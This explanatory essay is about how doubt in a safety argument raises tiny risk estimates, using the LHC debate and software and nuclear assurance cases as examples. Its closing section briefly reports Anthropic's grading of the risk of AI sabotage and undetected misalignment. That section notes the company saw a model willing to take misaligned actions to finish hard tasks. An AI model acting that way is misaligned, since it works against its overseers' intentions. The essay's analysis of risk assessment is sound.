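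If teams are as likely to make mistakes on dangerous experiments as on safe ones, they will also miss one of the 1,000 dangerous experiments. About ten million experiments then have reassuring reports, and one of them is dangerous, so the overall probability is one in ten million. One of the 10,000 unsound reports is for that dangerous experiment, so the fallback probability is one in 10,000, the same as the prior.

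Now suppose the danger in an experiment often comes from a process that nobody knows about, which therefore also makes the analysis wrong. Teams might then miss one dangerous experiment in ten. A hundred deadly experiments would get reassuring reports, and the overall probability would rise to one in 100,000. The table shows the results for several miss rates.

| Share of dangerous experiments that get a reassuring report | Fallback probability | Overall probability | Factor by which a report lowers the prior |
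|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 (blind mistakes) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| all of them | about 1 in 11 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 (no effect) |

If teams miss one dangerous experiment in ten instead of making blind mistakes, the risk rises a hundredfold, but the share of unsound reports rises only from one in 1,000 to one in 990. Someone auditing the reports for flaws would hardly notice the difference. A reader therefore cannot work out which row applies from the kind of error rates that journals and hospitals collect, and needs to know how often teams miss real dangers. The top row is possible too, since a team that sees a hint of danger may look much harder.

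Ord believed that the LHC was a case of shared cause. Physicists know that relativity and quantum mechanics do not fit together, he wrote in *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, and the conflict concerns tiny objects that are extremely dense or very fast, the kind the collider works with. A gap in the theory there could make a calculation about black holes wrong and also hide whatever makes them dangerous. This is a good reason to distrust an argument that relies on black holes evaporating, but a weaker reason to distrust the argument from old neutron stars, which was designed for the case in which they do not evaporate. That argument still needs some theory about how black holes form and grow.

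### Mangano's objection

Ord concluded in his Oxford talk that CERN should not switch the collider on. Mangano, who had presented the official safety findings at the same conference, objected "furiously", according to Reason, that the one-in-a-thousand figure could apply to everything. Ord replied that the analysis applied only to experiments that threaten humanity's survival, not to those whose results people could later put right. Ronald Bailey, who was reporting on the conference, asked him whether he could think of another experiment or situation it applied to. Ord looked surprised and reluctantly said no.

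Spelled out, Mangano's complaint becomes an argument that leads somewhere absurd:

1. Any argument that an action is safe has some chance of being unsound, perhaps one in a thousand.
2. If the argument is unsound, the action might destroy the world.
3. So every action has a chance of destroying the world that is too high for such stakes.
4. Nobody should take an action with a chance like that.
5. So nobody should do anything, even drop a pencil.

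Ord's spoken answer does not refute this argument, because anyone who accepts the second step has already counted the pencil among the things that threaten humanity's survival. Ord also needed a way to decide which actions belong in that group before assessing their risks.

The mistake is in the third step, and the same mistake would give us reason to fear a boiling kettle. The pencil "might destroy the world" only in the sense that nobody can rule it out, and we can't infer from that how likely a catastrophe is if the argument is wrong.

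The fourth step is also faulty, as Ord and colleagues argue in their joint paper. No plausible mechanism connects a dropped pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to bring disaster, and the expected losses cancel. This reply doesn't require knowing how small the probability is, because a choice between two actions depends only on the difference between their risks, and here there is no reason to think they differ.

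### Mechanisms and balancing harms

The philosopher Hansson had already worked out rules for such cases in a debate about nanotechnology, engineering at nearly the scale of atoms. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) discusses "mere possibility arguments", which draw a conclusion just from the fact that an action *can* lead to some result. Some of these arguments are good. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol and puts it to his head for fun, "it can be loaded" is a good reason not to pull the trigger, even if nothing suggests that it is. But people can invent an unlimited number of these arguments, because almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in a war.

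Hansson proposes two tests. His *test of alternative causes* is whether the feared result is just as plausible without the action. The pencil example fails this test, and so does the quarrel that ends in a war, since staying at home could also start one. His *test of alternative effects* is whether the action might equally well have an opposite result that matters at least as much. A tiny device that carries drugs through the body might prove poisonous after years of use, but it might also cure people whom present treatments cannot. Hansson adds that when the two possibilities matter equally, the objection to acting fails, but that alone is not a reason to act.

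The black-hole fear passes the first test because it involves a mechanism that would operate only if CERN ran the machine. Cosmic rays mostly make fast products, while the collider could make slow ones. Ord was looking for this difference between the LHC and the pencil when Mangano challenged him.

But mechanisms are easy to invent. Sandberg pointed out that if he started talking about "self-replicating meson molecules", people would automatically assign them some risk although he had given no information. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel argued in his blog post *Three arguments against turning the Large Hadron Collider on* that nobody should take an avoidable "known hazard" of destroying everything of value when its probability is unknown. By a known hazard he meant one that people cannot rule out. Sandberg replied in the comments that he could then add to the world's known hazards by spending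 an evening thinking up disasters.

Only one disaster can be the one that ends the world, so the probabilities of all the candidates cannot add up to more than 1. If Sandberg thought up 5,000 disasters and a listener gave each a chance of one in a thousand, the probabilities would add up to 5. The average invented disaster must therefore get a very low probability, and a critic who wants to give her own a higher one needs evidence that it is more likely than average. This limit doesn't show which of the 5,000 deserve attention. That October, Sandberg (2008) conceded the problem when he wrote that for global risks "we no longer have a rational way of telling what we can safely ignore".

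Breaking a mechanism into the conditions it needs lets a reader look for evidence about each one separately. A commenter on Shackel's post, who ran a website about the LHC's dangers, listed four: the collider makes black holes, they do not evaporate, the Earth's gravity captures at least one, and it grows exponentially. If all four hold, he wrote, the chance of destruction might be close to 100%. To get the fallback probability, a reader has to multiply that figure by the chance that all four hold if the safety report is unsound. If she gives each condition, for example, a one in ten chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the result is about one in 10,000.

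It is harder to weigh the harms of acting against those of not acting for a collider than for a pencil. Shackel calculated that if running the collider for a week had a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying everything, that week would have to increase the total value of the present and future by more than a billionth to be worthwhile, which he did not find credible. Sandberg thought CERN might have done that much good. Another commenter claimed that knowledge from the LHC was at least 100 billion times more likely to save humanity than the machine was to destroy it, but gave no basis for the figure. Someone else pointed out that technology from nuclear research might one day deflect an asteroid, a benefit nobody anticipated when people were worrying about the first atomic bombs.

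Benefits like these belong in the calculation, but they do not automatically cancel the risk. In the pencil example they do cancel, because we have no information to separate the two options, but here we have some on each side and have to weigh it. If CERN had spent another year checking its safety case, it would have delayed the knowledge by a year, while a disaster would have been permanent. The possible benefits are therefore a better argument against banning the collider than against checking it again.

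### Tiny probabilities that nobody should doubt

Ord and colleagues hold that people can be justified in believing in a probability below, say, one in a million, although some people take their argument to show otherwise. They argue, crediting Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, that we could not run lotteries if we could not correctly predict probabilities that low.

A lottery that draws six balls from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results. A person cannot give every combination a chance of at least one in a million, because the chances would add up to about 14, and probabilities cannot total more than 1. As with Bob's ticket, the fallback probability equals the model output, so her estimate stays the same even if she doubts the organizers' mathematics or the draw.

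Repetition can also justify a tiny figure. If a type of engine part has worked on 30 million flights without breaking, the 3/n rule excludes a failure rate above about one in ten million per flight, provided that future flights resemble past ones. For disasters that have never happened, Ord and colleagues suggest checking a model against smaller, more common ones. A model that gives the chance of a planet-wrecking asteroid impact should also give the frequency of small impacts, which astronomers can count. If the two frequencies match, the probability that the argument is wrong goes down, although the model could still be wrong about the largest bodies if some process matters only for them.

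We can't estimate the chance of a collider disaster from symmetry, as we can with a lottery, or from a long record of trials whose failures left survivors to report them. The estimate has to rest on the argument and the prior. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky wrote that a lottery device with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him far more than the LHC. Yet he doubted that he could make a million statements with as much authority as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. He admitted that these reactions were inconsistent and did not know how to reconcile them.

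They may be easier to reconcile than he thought, if "as much authority" means arguments of equal strength. Among a million such statements, perhaps a thousand rest on unsound arguments. How many of the thousand are false depends on how plausible each was to begin with. Many might be false if they were about medicines or bridges, but if each said that some experiment will not end the world, all thousand might still be true. So Yudkowsky could expect to be wrong many times in a million and still put the LHC's risk below one in a million, as long as he has grounds for a low prior probability of catastrophe.

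### Who has to justify the figure

Ord and colleagues put the burden of proof on the collider's defenders by asking for a substantive argument before anyone assumed a fallback probability below 0.15%. Shackel's principle went further and required CERN to rule out the hazard altogether. That is too much to ask because, as Mangano objected, nobody can rule out everything.

A German citizen living in Zurich feared that the LHC would destroy the Earth, in the worst case within five years. She wanted her government to press CERN to stay at the energies of older accelerators, at least until someone had disproved the warnings by observation. Germany's highest court refused to take up her complaint in February 2010, but part of its reasoning favored her side (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). It held that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and that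 science must "practically" exclude a disaster of apocalyptic size as a result of a research project.

But she first had to show that a danger existed. According to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the court found that she could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen. The judges said that even the scientists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, which depended on many uncertain premises. They reasoned that if the state had to refute every warning, it could not separate relevant warnings from hypothetical prophecies, and large experiments in basic physics would be impossible. In their view, everyone in a technological society has to bear the remaining uncertainty.

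In terms of the formula, a critic must give some reason to think that the fallback probability is more than negligible before the state has to show that the danger is practically excluded. This rule deals with the pencil and the meson molecules, but it protects no one from a danger that nobody has described. An islander who tried to stop Castle Bravo in 1954 could hardly have given a coherent account of lithium-7, which the designers had overlooked. A court may have no better rule, since it cannot do the physics. The people running an experiment can do more, because they know far more about it than any complainant.

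Ord and colleagues therefore recommend assigning a "red" team to try to demonstrate a risk and a "blue" team to try to assess it objectively, with each criticizing the other's work in turn. If capable people search hard for a way the catastrophe could happen and find none, that is evidence that it is unlikely even if the safety argument is wrong. Ord thought this kind of evidence was missing. In the comments on his own post, he complained that CERN appeared to have asked its scientists not to discuss the safety question at all.

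### A number, a range or neither

Yudkowsky accepted Ord's reasoning when it was stated without numbers, that the papers might be wrong and nobody knows what would happen then. But he objected to assigning a probability of at least one in a thousand both to the papers being wrong and to a catastrophe if they are. He wrote that figures "pulled out of thin air" make shaky reasoning seem authoritative. He preferred to debate the general rule of banning physics experiments whenever the proof of safety is less than certain, because people would then think of more past cases and more consequences.

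He also thought it disingenuous to suggest that more analysis could settle the matter, since no physics paper can remove all doubt about the analysis. That is true, but a paper can reduce the doubt. If Giddings and Mangano's neutron-star argument works, it covers cases in which the earlier arguments fail, so a reader who had put the fallback probability at one in a thousand has a reason to lower it.

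Doing without numbers is also difficult, because people still have to decide whether to switch on the machine. Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* begins its case for numbers by pointing out that everyone finds it meaningful to say humanity "probably" won't land on Mars before 2050, even without a mathematical model. "Who knows?" is vaguer than "probably", and a listener can take it to mean one in ten or one in a trillion.

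A single number can also mislead when it is chosen out of ignorance. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* warns that choosing such a figure does not limit what the true value can be. The true value could still be 1/100 or 1/1,000,000, and the error carries into any later calculation. Ord has since become more guarded about precision. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he tells readers of his book *The Precipice* that his figures are meant to show "the right order of magnitude".

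A range with reasons for both ends is easier to defend than a single figure or no estimate at all. Suppose a reader thinks the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong lies between one in a million and one in 100, and gives the argument one chance in a thousand of being unsound. Multiplying the two puts the minimum overall chance of catastrophe between one in a billion and one in 100,000. If she would accept the experiment even at one in 100,000, or refuse it even at one in a billion, she doesn't need a narrower range.

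Otherwise she has to weigh the values within the range, and the high ones count for most. If she thinks one in a million, one in 100,000, one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in 100 are equally likely, her average is about one in 450, well above the middle value of one in 10,000. The top value alone accounts for 90% of that average. Changing the lowest value from one in a million to one in a billion would make almost no difference to her decision, so she should focus on whether one in 100 is believable at all.

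## How safety engineers count doubt about their own arguments

In the early 1990s British regulators had to decide whether to license Sizewell B, a nuclear reactor whose main protection system ran on software. The original requirement allowed that system to fail in no more than one emergency in 10,000, and industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. The engineers then reviewed the safety case for the whole plant and found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could claim higher reliability for a simpler backup system. The regulators accepted this, and extensive testing later supported the new figure.

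Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recall that the reasoning at Sizewell at one stage seemed to go roughly like this: we are reasonably confident that the system fails less than once in 10,000 times, so we will claim only one in 1,000, which is so cautious that we can treat it as true. People reason the same way when they allow an hour for a forty-minute drive. Whether this works depends on how confident "reasonably confident" is, and nobody at Sizewell put a number on it.

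### The worst case

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, had already worked out how to find it. An engineer claims that a system's probability of failure, each time someone needs it, is at most y. Her confidence in the claim is 1 − x, so x is her doubt. She isn't willing to say anything more. If she is right, the probability of failure could still be as high as y. If she is wrong, she has said nothing about how wrong, so the system might fail every time. Taking the worst value in each case gives

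(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = **x + y − xy**

To support one in 1,000 with a claim of one in 10,000, she needs

x + 0.0001 − 0.0001x ≤ 0.001

which means that x can be at most 0.0009/0.9999, or about 0.09%. Both papers give the same answer in the form of a required confidence of 99.91%. The engineers at Sizewell could have relied on their reasoning only if they expected to be wrong about no more than one such claim in 1,100.

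Even 99% confidence in a claim that the chance of failure is one in 10,000 supports a figure of only about one in 100. Strengthening the claim to one in a million makes almost no difference, because the 1% doubt remains. Bloomfield and colleagues call this kind of reasoning "unforgiving". To support a figure of one in 100,000, an expert would have to be more than 99.999% confident, and they doubt that real experts would say so, or that anyone would believe them. Yet some aircraft systems must meet a limit of one failure in a billion hours, and some railway signals one in a trillion.

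Much of the harshness comes from assuming that the system always fails if the claim is false. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a milder version, in which the engineer is sure that she is not wrong by more than a factor of 100. A false claim of one in 10,000 then means one in 100 at worst, and the sum becomes

(1 − x) × 0.0001 + x × 0.01 ≤ 0.001

Her doubt can now be as high as 9%, a hundred times what the first version allowed. But she has to defend the factor of 100, which they think is harder. The collider critics have the same difficulty with the fallback probability.

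Doubt raises the estimate even without a worst case, because the true rate could be further above the most likely value than below it, which pulls up the average. An engineer might think a failure rate of three in 1,000 is most likely but accept that it could be several times higher. In Bloomfield and colleagues' model, if she is only about 67% sure that the rate is below one in 100, her average is one in 100. They also asked 12 experts to judge a real type of safety function. Three were strong doubters. The other nine were about 90% confident that the failure rate was below one in 100, yet their average was also about one in 100.

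Safety assessors who are unsure of a claim often mark it down by a factor of ten, and these results suggest they are right to. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a factor of at least 100 for a case that relies mainly on the developers having followed a prescribed process.

### An upper limit and a lower limit

The engineers and the collider critics both start from the law of total probability, which includes the unknown probability of failure if the argument is wrong. The engineers set this probability to 1, so their result is an upper bound on the real probability of failure. Ord and colleagues estimate it and leave out the model's output instead, so their result is a lower bound.

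In the earlier example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion and has one chance in 1,000 of being wrong. The engineers' upper limit on the risk is then just over one in 1,000, and the critics' floor is one in a million. A regulator who can accept the upper limit can approve the project without further argument, and one who finds even the floor too high can refuse it. If the acceptable risk is one in 100,000, which lies between the two, the regulator has to estimate the fallback probability.

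The doubts in the two sums also differ slightly. The engineer's x is the chance that her claim is *false*, while the argument-failure probability is the chance that the argument for it is *unsound*. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so putting a raw error rate for published papers into the worst-case formula will usually give a higher limit than necessary.

### Learning from operation without failure

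The longer a system keeps working, the less reason people have to doubt it. The 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues shows how much their doubt should fall, and a simple case takes only a little arithmetic.

Picture 1,000 new systems, all with equally good evidence behind them. An engineer is 90% confident that a system like this has no dangerous faults at all, so about 900 of them will never fail. The other 100 are flawed, and she has no idea how badly. If they failed on every mission, the first mission would expose them all. If they failed once in ten million missions, nearly all would go unnoticed, but they would add hardly any risk. The worst case is somewhere in between, and for a record of 1,000 missions it is a failure rate of about one in 1,000. A system that bad has a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of completing 1,000 missions without a failure. So 37 flawed systems are left, along with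 the 900 perfect ones, and the risk on the next mission is

(37/937) × (1/1,000) ≈ 0.00004

or four in 100,000. The paper's exact calculation gives 0.000039. Before the first mission, the worst case was 10%.

The table shows how the worst case falls for two engineers. One is 90% confident that the system fails at most once in 2,000 missions, and the other is 90% confident that it has no faults.

| Missions without failure | 90% confident of at most 1 failure in 2,000 | 90% confident of no faults |
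|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 10 | about 1 in 240 | about 1 in 270 |
| 100 | about 1 in 1,100 | about 1 in 2,600 |
| 1,000 | about 1 in 1,900 | about 1 in 26,000 |

However long the system runs, the first engineer's figure can never fall below one in 2,000, but the second engineer's can get arbitrarily close to zero. The first engineer's figure has a floor because her worst case is a system that only just meets her claim. Bishop and colleagues suspect that experts would find the second belief easier to hold. An expert can explain why she thinks a very simple program with a formal proof might be completely correct. She would find it much harder to justify the claim that a complicated program certainly contains faults but that they will almost never matter.

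In their 2024 paper on inevitable doubt, Bishop and colleagues consider a claim, held with 80% confidence, that a system will have at most one accident in 100,000 missions. The worst-case accident risk falls to about one in 10,000 only after 1,000 missions without an accident.

This also helps explain how airliners can be so safe when nobody can test them enough. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024) that testing alone would take around 115,000 years to show a failure rate of one in a billion hours. Regulators instead start with a design they have good reason to think is free of critical faults. They need only enough assurance for the first few aircraft and months, and the record from those months then supports a larger fleet.

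The calculation is valid only if the past missions were like the future ones and someone would have noticed a failure. A thousand flights in good weather are little evidence that a plane is safe in storms, and a faulty alarm that never sounds will appear to have a perfect record if nobody notices what it missed.

### When the first failure would be the last

An airline can limit its losses by starting with a few aircraft. If one crashes, investigators find the cause and the manufacturer changes the design. Nobody can limit the losses from a disaster that kills everyone, or learn from it afterwards.

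Suppose the builders of a machine are 90% confident that it cannot destroy the world. By the arithmetic above, they would need roughly 400,000 runs without a disaster to bring the worst-case risk of the next run down to one in ten million. But the worst-case risk is highest on the first run, at 10%, and they must decide whether to start that run before they have any record. Later runs would be much safer, but only because the builders had already taken the 10% risk. If people can take an action only once and cannot undo it, a 'safety record' cannot reduce the risk because there are no later runs.

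This applies to colliders too. A collider makes billions of collisions, and each harmless one is evidence about the next, but CERN had to decide to switch its collider on before it had any of that evidence.

Engineers can learn from smaller failures. Bishop and colleagues point out that operators watch for near misses as well as accidents. If a catastrophe would normally follow a series of survivable faults, then a long period without those faults is evidence of safety. The strength of this evidence depends on the reason for expecting a warning. It is useful for reactors, where several faults usually precede a meltdown, but not for vacuum decay, which would happen without warning.

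### Two arguments with a shared cause

If the builders cannot learn from failures, they can look for a second argument, as physicists did when they layered their arguments about black holes. For military software, a British defense standard from the 1990s recommended a "two-legged" case, in which two different arguments support one claim. But according to the 2011 paper, the standard gave no guidance on how much confidence the second argument added.

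If each argument has a 1% chance of failing, and they fail independently, then both fail 0.01% of the time. But perhaps both use the same measurement, which has one chance in 1,000 of being badly wrong. When it is wrong, both arguments fail. When it is right, each fails independently about 0.9% of the time, so that each still fails 1% of the time overall. The chance that both fail is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.009 × 0.009 ≈ 0.0011

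or about 0.11%, eleven times as high as before. The table repeats the sum for other shared causes.

| Chance that a shared cause defeats both | Chance that both arguments fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.01% | same |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 0.02% | 2 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 0.11% | 11 times |
| 1 in 200 | about 0.5% | 50 times |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 100 times |

A shared cause that accounts for only a tenth of each argument's failures therefore removes most of the benefit. Adding more arguments doesn't help if they use the same measurement, because all of them will fail together at least once in 1,000 times. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a 2026 paper on robot safety, warns against pooling evidence without considering dependence. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) says that combining alternative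 arguments can reduce the number of assumptions the conclusion depends on. A second argument that needs all the same assumptions does not reduce that number.

### Twenty-seven programs

People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Engineers once hoped to get very reliable software by having several teams write programs for the same job and taking a majority vote of the programs' outputs. This works best if the programs fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran an experiment to test whether they do.

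Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs, without cooperating, from one specification for a simplified missile-defense problem. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random test cases. Six programs never failed, and all 27 got more than 99% of the cases right. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same case about 130 times. They did so 1,255 times, and on two of those cases eight programs failed.

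The students' programs could fail together even without copying, because some cases were harder than others. Suppose one case in 100 is hard, each program has a 10% chance of getting a hard case wrong, and no program gets an easy case wrong. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all cases. Multiplying 0.1% by 0.1% would give one joint failure in a million cases. But two programs both fail on 1% of the hard cases, and hard cases are 1% of the total, so they fail together once in 10,000 cases.

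The experiment used students and a single problem, so its numbers don't apply to other work. A second program was still useful, since most of the failures were not shared. But the result is a reason to doubt that two safety reports are independent just because the teams never met. If the physics is hardest at the point where the danger would arise, both teams may make mistakes there.

In 2007, Bev Littlewood and David Wright built a mathematical model of a two-legged argument for a safety system. One leg was based on testing and the other on formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. In one fairly plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt about the claim to a third. That is a worthwhile gain, but an independent leg with a 10% chance of failing would have cut it to a tenth.

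They also found that a second leg can *reduce* confidence even when all its evidence is favorable. For example, engineers might prove that a program meets its specification, then test it with a checker written from the same specification. If the program passes every test, including some that good programs usually fail at first, the engineers may suspect that the specification requires too little, which would make the proof weaker evidence too. Littlewood and Wright took no position on how often this happens with real experts and systems.

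Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, use a faulty specification as their example of a shared cause. Using invented numbers, they calculate that an incorrect program would pass its tests 33% of the time. That figure must be wrong, because their table gives an incorrect program a 5% chance of passing if the checker is good and a 30% chance if it is bad, so the overall chance can't exceed 30%. The numbers in the table give about 14%.

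Even this paper, which is about how much to trust careful arguments, contains a calculation error, but the error does not change its conclusion that engineers should first make sure the specification is easy to test. Doing so reduces the share of incorrect programs that pass from 33% to 13% on the published figures, and from about 14% to about 8% on the corrected ones.

### Checking by other people

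A reader could have found that error by redoing the sum, the simplest kind of replication. Replication helps more when the second team redoes more of the work. The argument in the earlier example had a 0.1% chance of a wrong theory, 2% of a wrong model and 1% of a wrong calculation, or about 3.1% in all. A team that repeated the calculation perfectly with the same model would lower the total only to about 2.1%. A team that built its own model from scratch might catch nine in ten of both the modeling and the calculation errors, lowering the total to about 0.4%. Neither team would notice a mistake in a theory that everyone accepts.

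Knight and Leveson's result suggests that nine in ten is optimistic for the hardest parts of a problem, which is a reason for the second team to use a different method. The rules for British nuclear plants, which Bishop and colleagues quote, require a team independent of the suppliers to check the finished software, preferably by diverse means. They also require an independent assessment of the tests.

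Bloomfield and Rushby give a more general rule for choosing what to check next. New evidence E₂ raises the probability of a claim C, beyond what earlier evidence E₁ supports, by a factor of

P(E₂|C and E₁) ÷ P(E₂|E₁)

The best new evidence is therefore a result that is likely if the claim is true and unlikely if it is false. Suppose a program has passed its tests, and an engineer is 90% confident that it is correct. More tests of the same kind would probably succeed either way, say 99% of the time if the program is correct and 95% if it isn't. If they succeed, her confidence rises only to 90.4%. A different kind of analysis might give a clean result 95% of the time for a correct program but only 20% of the time for an incorrect one. That clean result would raise her confidence from 90% to 97.7%.

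Replication is less suited to finding what the original team never thought of, because the second team starts from the same question. Ord and colleagues propose opposed teams to fill this gap. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building safety cases, anyone who doubts a step in an argument records an objection to it, called a *defeater*. The developers have to refute it, change the argument or the system, or openly accept it as a remaining doubt. They keep refuted defeaters on record so that later reviewers can see what earlier ones thought of. Bloomfield and Rushby also want developers to raise objections to their own case, to guard against seeing only what supports it.

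If a hostile team finds no serious flaws in an argument, the value of that result depends on how good the team is at finding them. Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being unsound. If the team would have found four in five serious flaws and reports none, the chance falls to about 0.2%. If it would have found only one in five, the chance is still about 0.8%. An outsider learns very little when a company picks its own reviewers, gives them a week, and truthfully announces that they found no serious flaw.

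### Soundness before numbers

Bloomfield co-wrote the 2007 paper that called for engineers to put numbers on their confidence, but numbers are secondary in his later work with Rushby. The main test in Assurance 2.0 is *logical soundness*, which requires that the evidence justify the claims based on it and that each further claim follow from the claims below it. They want the justification to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. They calculate a probability only after a case has passed this test, and in 2024 they described the results as having "limited absolute significance". They use these probabilities mainly to compare arguments and find weak spots.

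They have good reason to be cautious. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined 12 published methods for calculating confidence in safety cases and found that all of them could give implausible results. In one type of example, 20 claims support a conclusion, 19 with a confidence of 99% and one with a confidence of 5%. The average is 94%, which looks reassuring, but if the conclusion needs all 20 claims, the argument has failed. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that in their method, the 5% claim would fail the soundness test before anyone calculated an average.

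They have also had to change how they calculate confidence. Their earlier method multiplied the confidence in every piece of evidence, so a case with 50 pieces at 99% each had an overall confidence of about 61%. Removing a piece of evidence raised the figure. In 2025 they stopped recommending this method for general use. The new method considers how several claims support a conclusion, for example whether the claims cover different hazards or back each other up.

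The new method can still mislead. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined doubt is 5% of 10%, so the confidence is 99.5%. But the assessor is only 90% sure that they are diverse and independent enough. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from testing alone. Discovering that two arguments overlap is no reason to throw both away. If the assessor falls back on the 95% in that case, the sum is

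0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 ≈ 0.99

and the second argument has helped after all. Someone who saw only the figure of 89.5% might have concluded that the analysis was a waste of money.

Other engineers prefer to avoid numbers. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, warn that probabilities suggest more precision than the underlying knowledge can support, and instead label each claim "true", "false" or "uncertain". A claim counts as true only if the evidence is consistent, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and both its source and the methods behind it are trustworthy. Their example is a computer program that looks for cracks in photographs. It found cracks in test images about as well as human experts did, but the experts might have found more by inspecting the real structure. Nobody had settled that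 question, so the claim that the program matches an expert's inspection stays "uncertain" regardless of its test scores.

The three labels work well for the crack detector, where the doubt is large and someone can resolve it. They are less suitable for very small risks. A claim that deserves 99% confidence and one that deserves 99.9999% would probably both count as "true", but for a disaster that must happen less than once in a million times, the difference could determine whether the risk is acceptable. A verdict that an argument is sound has the same limitation. Reviewers who give that verdict are sometimes wrong, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that even indefeasible assurance falls short of certainty.

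Describing probabilities in words can also cause serious mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that American officials planning the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba understood the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the invasion's failure. They discuss this alongside the managers' figures for the space shuttle, which gave false comfort.

Bishop and colleagues argued in 2024 that leaving this doubt out of the figures deprives decision makers of a basic check for errors. They consider a new aircraft with a claimed accident rate of one in a billion flights. The assessors are 99% confident in the claim and sure that the rate is no worse than one in 1,000 even if they are wrong. The worst case for the next flight is then

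0.99 × 0.000000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

or one in 100,000, ten thousand times the claimed rate. The 99% is only a judgment, and so is the one in 1,000. But a regulator who sees them written down can ask where they came from, and one who sees only "one in a billion" may not realize that anyone had to make them.

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report includes a formula for the effect of being wrong, citing a 2018 publication of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Ord and colleagues applied the same formula, with different symbols, to the collider, so the two groups do not really disagree.

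## Low AI risk estimates and the doubts of outside reviewers

A regulator told that an aircraft will crash once in a billion flights can ask how much to adjust that figure for the chance that the analysis is wrong, but outsiders reading an AI company's risk assessment often have no figure to adjust. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its grade for the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Without figures, the change could mean a hundredfold increase, for example from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, or an increase of only half, from 2% to 3%.

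### Grades in words

Anthropic has used only a few similar phrases since its first report of this kind, the subject of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In the table, "sabotage" means actions by a model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe.

| Date of report | Risk | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
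| February 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Automated research and development | Very low |
| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |
| August 2026 | Automated research and development | Low |
| August 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | Low but not negligible |

These phrases don't form a clear scale. It is hard to say, for instance, whether "low but not negligible" is worse than "low". In another assessment Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than" before, without saying how much higher. The company had seen its AI show a willingness to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, but did not believe this significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

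Words like "unlikely" also make it hard to check how an argument fits together. In its August report, Anthropic claims that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (the kind that would show up across many situations) is "very unlikely" in its models. It supports this with four lines of evidence. It rates such misalignment "unlikely" based on each of the first two, its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests. It rates it "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two, its experience with adversarially designed training and the way it trained these models.

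Whether those four ratings add up to "very unlikely" depends on whether the findings are independent. Suppose a reader starts at even odds, and an "unlikely" finding on its own would lower her estimate to 20% and a "somewhat unlikely" one to 35%. If the four findings are independent, together they lower it to about 2%. If all four depend on one belief, such as that a badly misaligned model would have revealed its misalignment by now, her estimate should stay near 20%. The ratings don't show which of these Anthropic had in mind.

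Anthropic has since applied, on October 26, to sell shares to the public. Infobae's *Anthropic advirtió a los inversores que su IA es un riesgo* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 335-page filing lists risks, including catastrophic or existential ones for humanity. Lawyers list everything that could go wrong in such a section so that no investor can sue later, whereas a company writes a risk report partly to explain why it can go ahead. The filing's darker tone therefore isn't evidence that Anthropic had changed its mind.

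### From words to numbers

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Under the code, they can express risk estimates as a score in words, a grid of likelihood against severity, or numerical ranges.

Some critics want AI companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a very advanced AI. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, who had earlier estimated the collider risk with Nick Bostrom, and several co-authors called for this estimate under the name "Compton constant". The name refers to Arthur Compton's risk limit for the first atomic bomb tests. Hans Bethe suspected that Compton made that number up, which would make it an awkward precedent.

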